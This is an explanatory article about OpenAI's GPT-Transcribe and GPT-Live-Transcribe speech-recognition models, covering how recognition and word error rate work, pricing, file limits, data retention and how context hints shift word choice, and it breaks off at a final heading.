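# OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe speech-to-text models

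## What OpenAI released and how speech recognition works

GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe are automatic speech recognition (ASR) models, which convert recorded or live speech into text. They were made by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists both models under 28 July 2026. OpenAI released them only to developers, without an app. A developer writes a program that sends audio to OpenAI through its API, the interface that programs use to communicate with its services, and gets text back.

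GPT-Transcribe is for finished recordings, such as a meeting, a voicemail or a folder of interviews. GPT-Live-Transcribe is for audio that is still arriving from a microphone or phone line. It returns text while the person is speaking and costs nearly four times as much per minute. GPT-Transcribe also works inside a Realtime session, a connection that stays open so that audio goes in and text comes back during speech. There it waits until the application marks a stretch of audio as finished (a committed turn) and then transcribes that stretch. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026), a guide for developers who are changing models, lists the belief that GPT-Transcribe cannot run in a live session as a common mistake.

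In its launch post on the company's developer forum, *GPT-Live-Transcribe and GPT-Transcribe*, OpenAI claims more accurate transcripts of real-world audio across accents and languages, and specifically mentions short phrases, numbers, specialist terms and speech over loud background noise. The post gives error rates only for whole test collections, with no separate figures for accents, numbers or noise, so readers have only OpenAI's word for each specific improvement. Both models also accept context, meaning text that the developer supplies with the audio to help recognition: a description of the recording, a list of terms that may come up, or the languages to expect.

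Microsoft also offers GPT-Transcribe to developers. Its catalogue entry, *gpt-transcribe* (version 2026-07-28), describes a real-time model with low-latency streaming, which is closer to OpenAI's description of GPT-Live-Transcribe. For anyone choosing from that catalogue, OpenAI's descriptions are the better guide to what each model does.

People who only use ChatGPT got a similar feature in November. Europa Press' *ChatGPT transcribe lo que dice el usuario a medida que habla* (2026) reported on the 19th that ChatGPT had gained live dictation, with text appearing as the user talks. Crónica Viva's *OpenAI incorpora en ChatGPT el dictado en tiempo real* (2026) reported that the feature reached all plans and platforms, and that OpenAI dropped the ten-minute limit on recordings at the same time. Crónica Viva does not name the model. It may be GPT-Live-Transcribe, but the similarity doesn't prove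 that.

### Where the "ambiguous words" claim comes from

*OpenAI busca revolucionar la transcripción de voz con GPT-Live-Transcribe y GPT-Transcribe* (2026), an article in the Colombian magazine Semana, promises in the line under its headline that the new models will produce more coherent and accurate transcripts because they make fewer errors on ambiguous words ("palabras ambiguas"). The magazine does not attribute the claim to anyone there.

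In the body of its article, Semana cites OpenAI's developer account on X and attributes to OpenAI the familiar claims about context, accents, short phrases, numbers, terminology and noise. *OpenAI引入两种转录模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, draws on the same announcement and includes the same list, along with more details such as prices and test scores, but does not mention ambiguous words. OpenAI's own texts do not mention them either. In the forum post, OpenAI wrote that both models "better understand context", and in the changelog it listed the kinds of context that a developer can supply.

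So the phrase looks like Semana's gloss on "context". The gloss is reasonable because context settles the meaning of an ambiguous word, but OpenAI hasn't published a count of errors on such words. The closest published figure is a score on OpenAI's new Context Aware ASR benchmark. OpenAI calls the score "semantic accuracy", apparently a measure of whether the transcript keeps the meaning. The live model's score rose from 38.5% to 44.6% when OpenAI added a free-form description of the recording. That is some evidence that context helps, but it would support Semana's wording only if the benchmark consisted largely of ambiguous words, and OpenAI's post doesn't describe what the benchmark contains.

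Semana is not a definitive source on how the models work either. The magazine says GPT-Live-Transcribe automatically uses earlier transcripts during a conversation, but OpenAI's general guide, *Transcription*, describes that behaviour for GPT-Transcribe when it runs in a Realtime session. For live transcription, the forum post lists earlier turns among the things developers can provide.

### How a recogniser turns sound into text

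OpenAI has not explained how the new models work inside. It did explain Whisper, the recogniser that it published in 2022, and the paper by Alec Radford and colleagues that accompanied it describes a design that is still a good guide to the general method. In outline:

1. The microphone measures air pressure many times a second. Whisper works with 16,000 measurements per second, so a phrase that lasts two seconds is a list of 32,000 numbers.
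2. Software cuts that list into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one starting every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each window holds in each of 80 frequency bands. The result is a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one side and pitch along the other. A vowel shows up as a few strong bands, an "s" as a smear near the top.
3. A neural network, the encoder, converts the spectrogram into a series of numerical summaries. Each one describes a moment of sound in the light of the sound around it.
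4. A second network, the decoder, produces the text piece by piece, where a piece is a word or a fragment of one. At every step it assigns a probability to each piece in its vocabulary, given the encoded sound and the text so far. The program picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the decoder signals the end.

The decoder chooses each word by weighing how well it fits both the sound and the text already transcribed, rather than by looking up the sound in a table. Without the text, the method would fail constantly, because the same sound often fits more than one word.

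Homophones are the clearest example. "Meet" and "meat" produce the same spectrogram, so a better microphone doesn't help. Names are harder because knowledge of the language isn't enough either, and nothing in the sentence shows whether a caller is Stephen or Steven. Word boundaries can also be ambiguous, because people don't pause between words, so "a nice man" and "an ice man" can sound the same. In one of OpenAI's worked examples for developers, a transcription model returned "I had otoo accident" when the speaker presumably said "an auto accident". The output matches the sound fairly well but makes no sense in English. OpenAI's remedy in that example is to transcribe with the context of the whole session.

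"Fifteen" and "fifty" can be confused even though they aren't homophones. Listeners rely on stress to tell them apart, since "fifteen" said alone usually has its stress on the second syllable and "fifty" on the first. But English speakers tend to shift the stress in "fifteen" to the first syllable when another stressed word follows, as in "fifteen Pine Street". "Fifteen" still has a longer vowel and a final "n", but the "n" runs into the "p" of "Pine", and a poor phone line can obscure both the vowel and the "n". Grammar doesn't help, because either number works in an address.

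A short formula, an application of Bayes' rule, captures how the two kinds of evidence combine:

P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

The left side is the probability that the speaker said these words, given the sound. It is proportional to the probability of the sound given those words, multiplied by the probability of the words before hearing the sound. Older recognisers computed the two factors with separate models. Whisper's decoder produces a single probability that combines them, but the same reasoning applies.

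For example, suppose a muffled recording fits "fifty" 1.2 times as well as "fifteen". If both house numbers are equally likely beforehand, the recogniser outputs "fifty". Now suppose the developer supplies the customer's address as context, which makes "fifteen" ten times as likely as "fifty" beforehand. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of about 8 to 1 (10 to 1.2) for "fifteen", so the recogniser outputs "fifteen" from the same recording. If the caller had clearly said "fifty", and the sound favoured it by 100 to 1, the recogniser would still correctly output "fifty" with the same context.

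When the sound is weak, a strong hint can put a word in the transcript that nobody said. This is called keyword hallucination, and OpenAI tells developers to test for it in its migration guide. Context also helps only if it is relevant to the choice between possible words. For example, "a call about a delivery" doesn't help the model choose between "fifteen" and "fifty".

Later words can also clarify earlier ones, which puts live transcription at a disadvantage. With a finished file, the encoder can use sound from before and after an unclear word, but a live model has to return text before the sentence is over. GPT-Live-Transcribe therefore has a delay setting that controls how much audio it takes in before it produces text. OpenAI describes this as a tradeoff between faster partial transcripts and a more accurate final transcript.

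### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate, or WER. Someone first writes down what the speaker really said, the reference. A program then lines up the recogniser's output with the reference in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), where one word stands in place of another; deletions (D), where a word is missing; and insertions (I), where the output has a word that nobody spoke. With N for the number of words in the reference,

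WER = (S + D + I) / N

Take a customer who says "ship the order to fifteen Pine Street by Friday", and a recogniser that returns "ship the order to fifty Pine Street Friday". Lined up, the two look like this:

| Reference | Output | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ship | ship | |
| the | the | |
| order | order | |
| to | to | |
| fifteen | fifty | substitution |
| Pine | Pine | |
| Street | Street | |
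| by | (missing) | deletion |
| Friday | Friday | |

There is one substitution, one deletion and no insertion, and the reference has nine words. The WER is 2/9, or about 22%.

The instruction still makes sense without "by", but "fifty" would send the parcel to the wrong house. If another recogniser returned "ship order to fifteen Pine Street Friday", leaving out "the" and "by", its WER would also be 22%, but the parcel would reach the right address. The scores are the same because WER gives every word the same weight. In its transcription guide, OpenAI advises developers not to rely on WER alone and to track the mistakes that matter to their application, such as errors in medication names in a clinic or order numbers on a support line.

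WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but don't add to N. If a caller says "yes" and the output is "yes I guess", the rate is 200%. WER also varies widely on short utterances, which are common in phone calls, because a single error changes the rate more when N is small.

Spelling conventions also affect WER. If a recogniser correctly transcribes an address as "15 Pine Street" but the reference text has "fifteen Pine Street", a direct word-by-word comparison counts a substitution. Testers usually convert both texts to a common form first, with the same rules for numerals, capitals and punctuation, but different rules give different rates for the same transcript. OpenAI's launch figures use the term "transcription error rate". This may well be WER under another name, but the forum post gives no formula for it.

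### OpenAI's earlier transcription models

Whisper came first, in September 2022. The Polish technology site CentrumXP quotes OpenAI as dating its first audio model to that year. Whisper was open source, so anyone could download it and run it on their own computer. In March 2023, OpenAI also began offering it through its API as whisper-1. An API reference on the documentation platform Mintlify identifies whisper-1 as the second version of the open-source Whisper.

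The next generation took its name from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model for text, images and sound. LLM Reference, a catalogue of AI models, dates gpt-4o-transcribe to 20 March 2025. A cheaper version, gpt-4o-mini-transcribe, appeared with it, and OpenAI later added gpt-4o-transcribe-diarize, which labels who said what. (The technical word for such labelling is diarization.)

A streaming model, GPT-Realtime-Whisper, followed on 7 May 2026. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced it for live captions and for notes that update during a meeting. Less than three months later, GPT-Live-Transcribe replaced it as OpenAI's recommendation for live audio. OpenAI calls the older model "GPT-Realtime-Whisper-1" in the July forum post and "GPT-Realtime-Whisper" in the changelog, but both names presumably refer to the same model.

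Sources differ on which of these models they treat as GPT-Transcribe's predecessor. OpenAI's migration guide is for users of whisper-1, and the launch scores relayed by IT之家 also use whisper-1 as the baseline. The trade publication The Decoder instead compares the new model with gpt-4o-transcribe, from 2025, in *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor*. The comparison with gpt-4o-transcribe is more useful to most current customers. Whisper-1 entered the API more than three years before GPT-Transcribe, so a large improvement over it is of little relevance to developers who have already moved to gpt-4o-transcribe.

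### What OpenAI has not disclosed

For Whisper, OpenAI published the architecture, the model sizes (the largest had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and the amount of training audio, 680,000 hours. It has published none of this for GPT-Transcribe or GPT-Live-Transcribe. The model page for the live version, OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe*, lists practical details for developers, such as price and rate limits, but little about the model itself except that it takes in audio and text and puts out text. The "GPT" in the names suggests a relation to OpenAI's language models, and the ability to take a written description as input fits with that, but OpenAI has not explained the relation.

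OpenAI has not described the new models' training data, so outsiders cannot rule out that it included public test recordings. A model trained on those recordings will do better on them than on new audio. The live model also has no dated version. OpenAI calls a fixed version that developers can select to keep behaviour the same a "snapshot", and the only snapshot on the model page is the plain name gpt-live-transcribe.

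### GPT-Live-1 is a different kind of model

GPT-Live-Transcribe is also easy to confuse with GPT-Live-1, which is built to talk with people. GPT-Live-1 belongs to a family of conversational voice models that OpenAI presented on 8 July 2026, in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), as the new models behind ChatGPT's voice mode. OpenAI released GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) describes a single model that listens and speaks at the same time, handles interruptions, and passes harder questions to a separate text model in the background.

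The older way to build a voice assistant is to have one model turn speech into text, a language model write a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. GPT-Live-Transcribe can be the first of these models. GPT-Live-1 handles listening and speaking together, which OpenAI says removes the delays and lost timing at each handoff between models.

GPT-Live-1 overlaps a little with the transcription models. It supplies a transcript of the conversation and accepts keyword hints, so a developer who builds a phone agent on it may not need a separate transcription model. The transcription models are the right choice for captions, meeting minutes or a searchable archive of calls, which need only the text.

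## Choosing between the file model and the live model

Developers can use the two models in four ways, and three of those run on GPT-Transcribe, the file model.

### Four ways of working

The simplest way to get a transcript is to upload a finished recording and receive the whole text in one reply. The program sends the file to the `/v1/audio/transcriptions` endpoint (the address for one kind of request) and names `gpt-transcribe` as the model. This suits jobs where nobody needs to watch the transcript appear, such as transcribing voicemail or processing recordings of old meetings overnight.

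A program can receive the transcript of an uploaded file in pieces by adding `stream=true` to the request. OpenAI then sends partial text in messages called deltas as the model works through the recording, followed by a final message with the full text. This helps when someone is waiting for the transcript. At the speed reported at launch, a 50-minute interview takes about a minute and a half to transcribe, and with streaming the user can start reading before it finishes.

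In a Realtime session, GPT-Transcribe transcribes committed turns, which are stretches of audio that the application has marked as finished. It can return deltas, but only after the speaker has stopped. OpenAI's *Realtime transcription* guide recommends using GPT-Transcribe this way only if developers specifically want transcription to wait for a committed turn or need to know which language the model detected.

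GPT-Live-Transcribe sends transcript deltas during speech when it processes continuous audio, but the application still commits each turn to get the final text.

### Streamed output does not require live input

Both models can stream text back as they transcribe, but GPT-Live-Transcribe also receives the audio piece by piece. A finished recording, such as one of a board meeting, doesn't need a live session, because an ordinary upload to GPT-Transcribe with `stream=true` also returns the text gradually. With GPT-Live-Transcribe, the program would have to send the recording in pieces at the higher live price, and the model would start transcribing each sentence before it had received the rest.

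The choice depends first on whether the recording is complete. A complete recording should go to the file endpoint, with streaming turned on only if someone will read the text before the transcript is finished. If the audio is still arriving, the choice depends on when readers need the text. GPT-Live-Transcribe is for readers who need it in the middle of a turn, while GPT-Transcribe on committed turns is enough for those who can wait until the speaker pauses. If nobody needs the text until the event is over, the application can record the audio and upload it afterwards, without a Realtime session.

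### What each model accepts and returns

The table draws on OpenAI's guides and on *Create transcription*, OpenAI's technical reference for the file endpoint. GPT-Transcribe has two columns because its inputs and outputs differ slightly between files and sessions.

| | GPT-Transcribe, files | GPT-Transcribe, committed turns | GPT-Live-Transcribe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endpoint | `/v1/audio/transcriptions` | Realtime transcription, over WebSocket only | Realtime transcription, over WebSocket or (for browsers) WebRTC |
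| Context fields | `prompt`, `keywords`, `languages` | The same, plus earlier turns automatically | `prompt`, `keywords`, `languages` |
| Detected languages | Yes | Yes | No |
| Timestamps | No | None documented | No |
| Speaker labels | No | No | No |
| Confidence scores | No | None documented | No |
| Output format | JSON (structured text), or deltas and a final text if streamed | Deltas and a final text after each commit | Deltas during speech, final text after each commit |

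WebSocket and WebRTC are standard ways to keep a connection open. GPT-Transcribe returns an empty list of languages when it cannot identify the spoken language.

The three missing outputs in the table limit how a transcript can be used. Without timestamps, a transcript can't become subtitles or link a quotation to its place in the recording. In an interview transcript without speaker labels, questions and answers run together in one block of text.

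The new models also omit confidence scores and return only the text. The older gpt-4o-transcribe can return a log probability for each piece of text, which a program can convert into an ordinary probability. In one of OpenAI's examples, a patient says "Hey, my knee is hurting", and the model gives "knee" a probability above 99.99% but "Hey" only about 35%. A clinic could use these probabilities to choose which words a human should check. Applications that depend on any of these outputs need a substitute before the older models shut down.

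### What the models cost

OpenAI charges for both models by the minute of audio. OpenAI's price list gives $0.0045 a minute for GPT-Transcribe and $0.017 for GPT-Live-Transcribe.

| Audio | GPT-Transcribe | GPT-Live-Transcribe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | $0.27 | $1.02 |
| 100 hours | $27 | $102 |
| 1,000 hours | $270 | $1,020 |

These prices still held in late November 2026. OpenAI listed the live model at $0.017 on November 23. The next day, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis listed GPT-Transcribe at $4.50 per 1,000 minutes, or $0.0045 per minute, in its *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*.

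OpenAI publishes one price for GPT-Transcribe, 27 cents per hour of audio, so a committed turn in a Realtime session should cost the same as an uploaded file of the same length. The price covers all audio, including silence and music. The extra cost is small for a few files but adds up for a phone system that transmits hold music all day.

Customers who need OpenAI to handle their data in a particular region pay 10% more for models released since 5 March 2026, including both of these. With that surcharge, a thousand hours costs $297 with GPT-Transcribe and $1,122 with GPT-Live-Transcribe. Customers switching to GPT-Transcribe pay 25% less than they did for gpt-4o-transcribe ($0.006 a minute), but 50% more than for gpt-4o-mini-transcribe ($0.003). GPT-Live-Transcribe costs the same as GPT-Realtime-Whisper.

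### The 25 MB file limit

OpenAI accepts files of up to 25 MB, so the maximum length of a recording depends on its format. Uncompressed mono audio with 16,000 samples a second and 16 bits per sample takes 32,000 bytes a second, so about 13 minutes fit. An MP3 at 64 kbit/s takes 8,000 bytes a second, so about 52 minutes fit. Uncompressed stereo at CD quality reaches the limit in less than two and a half minutes.

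The easiest fix for a file that is too large is to compress it. OpenAI accepts MP3, M4A, OGG, FLAC and several other formats, and 64 kbit/s is usually enough for speech. If the file is still too big, the developer has to split it.

OpenAI advises against splitting a recording mid-sentence, because the lost context can make the transcript less accurate. If a cut lands inside "fifteen" in "ship the order to fifteen Pine Street", one file ends with "fif", the next begins with "teen Pine Street", and neither contains the number. Cutting between words is better, but it still separates words from context that helps the model recognize them. Cutting at a pause is safer. OpenAI's sample programs for long recordings cut at exactly ten minutes, even if the speaker is mid-sentence, so developers who copy them should change that part. The prompt for each new piece can also include context from the previous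 one.

The file endpoint has an optional setting, `chunking_strategy`, that makes OpenAI's server split the audio at pauses. The split happens only after the upload, so the 25 MB limit still applies.

### Speed and rate limits

At launch, The Decoder reported that GPT-Transcribe processes recordings about 34 times faster than real time, so an hour of audio would take about 1 minute 46 seconds. More recent measurements from Artificial Analysis are higher. The Japanese version of its leaderboard, *音声文字起こしAIモデル・プロバイダーランキング*, showed 48.4 times real time on 17 November, and the English version showed 63.6 a week later.

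A jump of that size within a week probably has more to do with OpenAI's servers than with the model. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* defines speed as the length of the audio divided by the time the service takes to respond, including network delay, and uses the median of the last seven days. Two older OpenAI models also sped up in the same week, gpt-4o-transcribe from 35.0 to 41.3 and gpt-4o-mini-transcribe from 47.9 to 71.9. For planning, 34 is a sensible cautious figure. Customers who care most about speed can find much faster services. Artificial Analysis measured Nova-3, from the speech company Deepgram, at 564 times real time.

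This measure doesn't apply to GPT-Live-Transcribe, which cannot finish before the speaker does. The relevant measure for the live model is how far its text lags behind the speech, which depends partly on the delay setting.

OpenAI also limits how much each account can send. For GPT-Live-Transcribe, it allows new paying accounts (tier 1) 500 requests and 60,000 tokens (small units of the data a model processes) a minute. The limits rise automatically with use and spending, up to 10,000 requests and 780,000 tokens a minute in tier 5. OpenAI bills this model by the minute, and the model page doesn't give a conversion between minutes and tokens, so a company that expects hundreds of simultaneous calls can't calculate whether they will fit within the limits. It would need to run a load test first. The limits for GPT-Transcribe appear in each account's settings.

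### Availability on Microsoft's Azure

Microsoft sells both models through Foundry, its Azure service for AI developers, at the same rates as OpenAI: $0.27 an hour for GPT-Transcribe and $1.02 for GPT-Live-Transcribe. Microsoft's announcement also describes the models' roles as OpenAI does, whereas the catalogue entry describes GPT-Transcribe as a live model. At the end of July, Microsoft listed GPT-Transcribe as generally available in three regions (Canada Central, France Central and India South) and promised to add more.

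The catalogue entry also gives GPT-Transcribe an output limit of 4,096 tokens, which is roughly 3,000 English words or 20 minutes of talk, so a 52-minute file would exceed it. The limit doesn't seem to apply on OpenAI's own service. Artificial Analysis has to cut long recordings of company earnings calls into nine-minute pieces for gpt-4o-transcribe, but it does not list GPT-Transcribe among the models that need this. Given the entry's other error, the number may be wrong for Azure too. Azure customers can easily check whether the transcript of a long recording includes its last sentence.

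### What OpenAI keeps

According to *Your data*, OpenAI's page on data controls, the company has not used data sent through its API for training since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in.

How long OpenAI keeps audio and text depends on the endpoint. For `/v1/audio/transcriptions`, OpenAI says it keeps no abuse-monitoring logs (records used to detect misuse) and stores nothing for later requests. For `/v1/realtime`, it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain customer content, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. OpenAI's retention table doesn't list transcription sessions separately, but they connect through an address under `/v1/realtime`, so 30 days is the figure to plan with.

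How long OpenAI keeps data sent to GPT-Transcribe depends on how the customer sends it. If a clinic uploads a consultation as a file, OpenAI keeps nothing, but if the clinic sends it through a Realtime session, OpenAI may keep the words in a log for a month. Customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the logs but requires OpenAI's approval.

Both models are also eligible for data residency, which keeps stored data in a chosen region. For the file endpoint, OpenAI can also process data within the United States or Europe. In most other regions, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, it offers only storage. All of this applies to OpenAI's own service, while Azure customers are covered by Microsoft's terms.

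### Three worked choices

An oral history project with 400 interviews of 75 minutes each, 500 hours in all, would use the file endpoint because the recordings are complete. It can leave streaming off because nobody will watch the text appear. At 64 kbit/s each interview is 36 MB, which is too large for one upload, so the project has to split each one in two at a pause. GPT-Transcribe costs $135 for the whole archive, against $510 for the live model. At 34 times real time, the work takes about 15 hours if the program sends one file at a time, and less if it sends several at once. OpenAI keeps no copy, which helps if the interviews are confidential. However, the transcripts will not show who is speaking, which may be the hardest problem to solve for interviews.

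GPT-Live-Transcribe is the better choice for a university that wants live captions for a 90-minute lecture, and it would cost $1.53. The audience needs each sentence while it is still relevant, but a lecturer may talk for a minute or more without a real pause, and GPT-Transcribe would show nothing until the application committed the turn. Committing every few seconds would show text sooner, but it would cut sentences in half, as splitting a file badly does. If students also want a transcript to study from, the university can record the lecture and run the file through GPT-Transcribe afterward for another 41 cents.

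The choice for the support line is less clear-cut. The audio is live, but the company wants an accurate record after each caller's turn, and the agent can already hear the caller, so nobody needs text mid-sentence. GPT-Transcribe on committed turns fits these needs. It receives each complete turn before transcribing it and automatically uses earlier turns as context. For 10,000 calls a month with four minutes of caller audio each, it costs $180 a month, compared with $680 for GPT-Live-Transcribe. The higher price makes sense only if the agent's screen or other software has to react while the caller is talking.

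Account numbers need extra care on such a line. In Microsoft's example, a caller says "8-4-7-2" and the transcript reads "eighty-four seventy-two", which can break an automated lookup. Since the model gives no confidence score, the application should check each number against customer records. The 30-day log may also be a problem if callers mention their health or finances. A company without Zero Data Retention can instead upload each turn as a short file, which OpenAI does not log, and include the earlier turns in the prompt.

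## Giving the models context so that they choose the right word

Context helps when the sound fits more than one word. How much it helps depends on what context the developer supplies and how the recogniser weighs it against the sound.

### How context shifts the odds

The formula for recognition needs one change to include context:

P(words | audio, context) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words | context)

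The second factor now depends on what the developer has supplied about the recording. Strictly, the first factor (the fit with the sound) should depend on this context too, but the formula leaves that out because context hardly changes how a given word sounds. A note about a bad phone line would be an exception.

In medical dictation, for example, "ileum" (the last part of the small intestine) and "ilium" (the broad upper part of the hip bone) sound the same. The first factor is therefore equal for both words, and only the second affects the choice. If "ileum" is somewhat more common in medical speech, the odds without context might be 60:40 in its favour, and the recogniser would write "ileum". If the developer then adds a prompt about a hip X-ray, the odds might move to 95:5 in favour of "ilium", and the recogniser would write "ilium" from the same sound.

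These numbers are invented, but they show how much the prompt's wording matters. Going from 40:60 to 95:5 multiplies the odds of "ilium" by 28.5. A prompt that mentioned only "a medical dictation" would barely change them, since both words are medical. Even the good prompt leaves a 5% chance of "ileum", and if a radiologist does mention that part of the bowel in a hip report, the model will probably write "ilium", the hip bone.

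Modern recognisers combine the two factors in a single probability for each piece of text, which Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, write roughly as follows:

P(next piece | text so far, audio, context)

The recogniser multiplies these probabilities along the sentence and searches for the text with the highest product. A single network produces each probability, so a developer cannot see how much the sound and the context each contributed. The network may also give the context too much or too little weight.

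### How engineers build context into a recogniser

The oldest of the common methods, boosting, changes the search and leaves the recogniser unchanged. During transcription, the program keeps several candidate texts and drops the unlikely ones. Boosting raises the score of any candidate that contains a listed word. For example, the recogniser might give "Chevonne" six times the probability of the similar-sounding "Siobhan". If "Siobhan" is on the list and the program multiplies the probability of listed names by 20, "Siobhan" wins by 20 to 6. Boosting can't help if the search has already dropped "Siobhan". Huber and Waibel describe the gains from a related technique, adding a language model to the search, as typically modest, because engineers train that model separately from the recogniser.

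Another approach is to train the recogniser to use a word list. Huber and Waibel built two versions on top of Whisper. In one, an added network turns each list entry into a numerical summary. At every step, extra layers in the decoder compare these summaries with the word in progress, pick the most relevant entry (or none) and use its spelling to help choose the output. In the other version, each entry becomes a temporary item in the decoder's vocabulary, so the decoder can output a whole unusual name in one step. During training, Huber and Waibel padded each list to 200 entries with irrelevant words so that the network would learn to ignore most of them.

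The newest method is to put the developer's context in the prompt of a language model that takes in audio. An encoder converts the sound into a form that the model can process alongside text. The prompt can help the model choose words that the prompt doesn't contain, which a word list can't do. Huber and Waibel give the example of a prompt that mentions Eastern Asia and the Pacific Rim, which can tip the model towards "Far East" over the similar-sounding "forest". They did not measure this effect, though, and their experiments used only lists.

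Language models can rely too heavily on such hints, and some developers train them not to. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) describes a recogniser whose training prompts contained words from the recording and sometimes other words that sounded the same or nearly the same, so the model couldn't succeed by copying whatever was in the prompt.

OpenAI has not disclosed which method its new models use. They accept free-form descriptions such as "a customer support call about billing", which suggests a prompted language model, since boosting cannot use such a sentence. OpenAI says on its *GPT-4o Transcribe* page that this older model "uses GPT-4o to transcribe audio", but its GPT-Live-Transcribe page has no similar statement. The keywords could go into the same prompt as the description or be processed separately. OpenAI forbids angle brackets and line breaks in keywords, which would make sense if its server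 inserts the keywords into a text template, but this is weak evidence.

### What belongs in each field

The `prompt` field is for describing the recording in ordinary prose, such as its topic, its setting, and who is talking about what. OpenAI tells developers not to use it to restate the task, as in "Please transcribe this audio accurately." A description such as "A radiologist dictates a report on a hip X-ray" is more useful because it changes which words are likely.

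According to OpenAI's *Speech to text* guide, users can also write a prompt to request punctuation, capital letters and filler words such as "um", or to select a writing system for a language that has more than one.

The `keywords` field takes a list of exact words or phrases, such as product names, medicines, acronyms and account numbers. Each term should be spelled as it should appear in the transcript, because the list also serves as a spelling guide. OpenAI stresses that keywords are hints and need not appear in the output, and it advises developers to include only relevant terms. One of its examples includes the account number AC-42 in both the prompt and the keywords, so repeating a term is evidently acceptable.

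The `languages` field lists the languages that the speakers may use. A caller in Montreal who says "oui" produces nearly the same sound as an English "we". If the developer lists both English and French, either word is a plausible transcription. GPT-Transcribe returns the languages it predicts rather than repeating the developer's list, so a reply that contains only French doesn't indicate an error.

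OpenAI accepts two-letter language codes such as `en` and `fr`, some three-letter codes such as `yue` for Cantonese, and three regional codes for Chinese (`zh-cn`, `zh-tw` and `zh-hk`). *Realtime*, OpenAI's technical reference for live sessions, mentions only two-letter codes, so a two-letter code is the safest choice for any language that has one.

Earlier turns have no field of their own. They help most with things a speaker explains only once. If a caller says "Steven with a v" in the first turn, that context can help the model write "Steven" in the fifth. Earlier turns could also preserve a mistake, because a name the model misspells in the first turn becomes part of the context for every later one.

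### A complete request

The following Python program sends a dictation to GPT-Transcribe with the three kinds of context that a file request accepts:

```python
from openai import OpenAI

client = OpenAI()

hints = {
    "keywords": ["ilium", "acetabulum", "Siobhan Keane"],
    "languages": ["en"],
}

with open("hip-xray.wav", "rb") as dictation:
    report = client.audio.transcriptions.create(
        file=dictation,
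        model="gpt-transcribe",
        extra_body=hints,
        prompt="A radiologist dictates a report on a hip X-ray.",
    )

print(report.text)
```

The program needs an API key in the environment variable `OPENAI_API_KEY`. The prompt is an ordinary argument, but `keywords` and `languages` go inside `extra_body`, as in OpenAI's Python examples. In a live session, the three fields have the same names and go in the part of the session settings that specifies the transcription model.

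A mistake in the context can stop the transcription altogether. OpenAI rejects the whole request, or the whole session update, in any of these cases:

- A keyword contains `<`, `>`, a line feed or a carriage return (the characters that mark a new line).
- The prompt is longer than the model allows. OpenAI's guides give no figure for this limit. For whisper-1, the old model, it was 224 tokens.
- A language code is unsupported or badly formatted.

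OpenAI also tells developers not to send the older `language` field together with `languages`. In a live session, `languages` must contain at least one entry, so a program that doesn't know the language should omit the field rather than send an empty list.

The rule about characters is the easiest to break by accident. A company that fills its keyword list from a product database may pick up a name with web formatting, such as "Premium<br>Plus", and that one entry is enough to block a list of fifty good ones. The program should check every term before it sends the request and report any it removes, because a missing keyword is hard to notice later.

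### Which model uses earlier turns automatically

OpenAI's documentation attributes this to GPT-Transcribe, and it should outweigh Semana on this point. OpenAI's guide to live sessions agrees with its general guide, and still included the statement in late November 2026. The statement covers GPT-Transcribe both in sessions that only transcribe and in sessions where it transcribes the user's speech while another model replies. OpenAI doesn't claim the same for GPT-Live-Transcribe in either guide.

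Semana's version probably comes from the launch announcement. OpenAI's forum post mentions earlier turns, and readers could easily take this to mean that the live model uses them by itself.

A developer who wants GPT-Live-Transcribe to use earlier turns as context should therefore send them. OpenAI documents no separate field for this, but it describes `prompt` as text that can "continue a previous audio segment". An application can change the prompt mid-session with another settings update. After each turn, it could add the last few sentences to the description of the call, but not the entire conversation, because the prompt has a length limit.

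If a phone system keeps one session open for multiple callers, names and topics from one conversation may automatically influence the transcript of the next. Opening a new session for each call avoids this.

### OpenAI's Context Aware ASR scores

OpenAI's published evidence that context helps is two pairs of scores on its own Context Aware ASR benchmark, each comparing a model with and without a free-form description of the recording. The score for GPT-Transcribe comes from OpenAI's announcement on X, as IT之家 relayed it.

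| Model | Without description | With description | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Transcribe | 41.6% | 45.2% | 3.6 points |
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 38.5% | 44.6% | 6.1 points |

If "semantic accuracy" is the share of items whose transcript keeps the meaning, then adding a description reduces GPT-Transcribe's failures from 584 to 548 per 1,000 items, and GPT-Live-Transcribe's from 615 to 554. These are net reductions, so the description may also have caused errors in some items that were right without it.

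OpenAI has not published the recordings, their number, their languages or the descriptions that went with them. It also has not explained who or what judges whether a transcript keeps the meaning. The number of recordings matters because chance affects the scores more in a small test. With 500 recordings, each score would have a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so chance might explain GPT-Transcribe's 3.6-point gain, but that would be unlikely with 10,000.

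OpenAI presumably chose items that are hard to get right without context, so the low scores don't mean that the models garble more than half of ordinary speech. But some failures remained even with context. Either the descriptions often lacked the information needed to identify the word, which would be a limitation of the test, or the models often failed to use it, which would be a limitation of the models. Two averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

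The live model trails the file model by 3.1 points without a description, but by only 0.6 points with one. OpenAI doesn't explain why the gap narrows. The live model may benefit more from a description because it has less of the speech that follows a word to use when choosing it.

The scores also cover only free-form descriptions. OpenAI has released no figures for keywords, language hints or earlier turns, although keywords are the obvious tool for transcribing names. The best evidence on these features comes from tests of other companies' models.

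### Descriptions compared with lists of names

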